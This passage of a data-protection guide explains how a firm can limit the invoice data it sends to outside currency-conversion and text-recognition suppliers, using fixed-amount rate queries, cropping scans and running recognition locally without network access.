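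The firm's main remaining control is to limit what it sends. Confidentiality terms in the contract may give the firm a claim against a supplier that misuses data, but the firm cannot check from outside whether the supplier follows them.

For currency conversion, the firm can avoid sending the invoice amount. It could write a small local tool that always asks the currency company to convert 1,000,000 dollars. If the answer is 920,000 euros, the local tool calculates that the 4,200 dollar invoice is worth 3,864 euros. Even if the company's program records every request, the company learns only that someone wanted a dollar-to-euro rate. This works if the rate doesn't depend on the amount. The local tool must fix the amount in its code, because a model that chose the amount could still send the real one.

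A text-recognition service needs the page itself, so the firm can remove less of the data, though it can crop out the bank details or cover the customer's name before sending the scan. It should also consider what the supplier will hold after a year of calls, because invoices that may be harmless to disclose individually together show the firm's customers, prices and turnover. If the firm can't accept that disclosure, it needs a tool that recognises text on the firm's own machine, where it can block the program's network access entirely.
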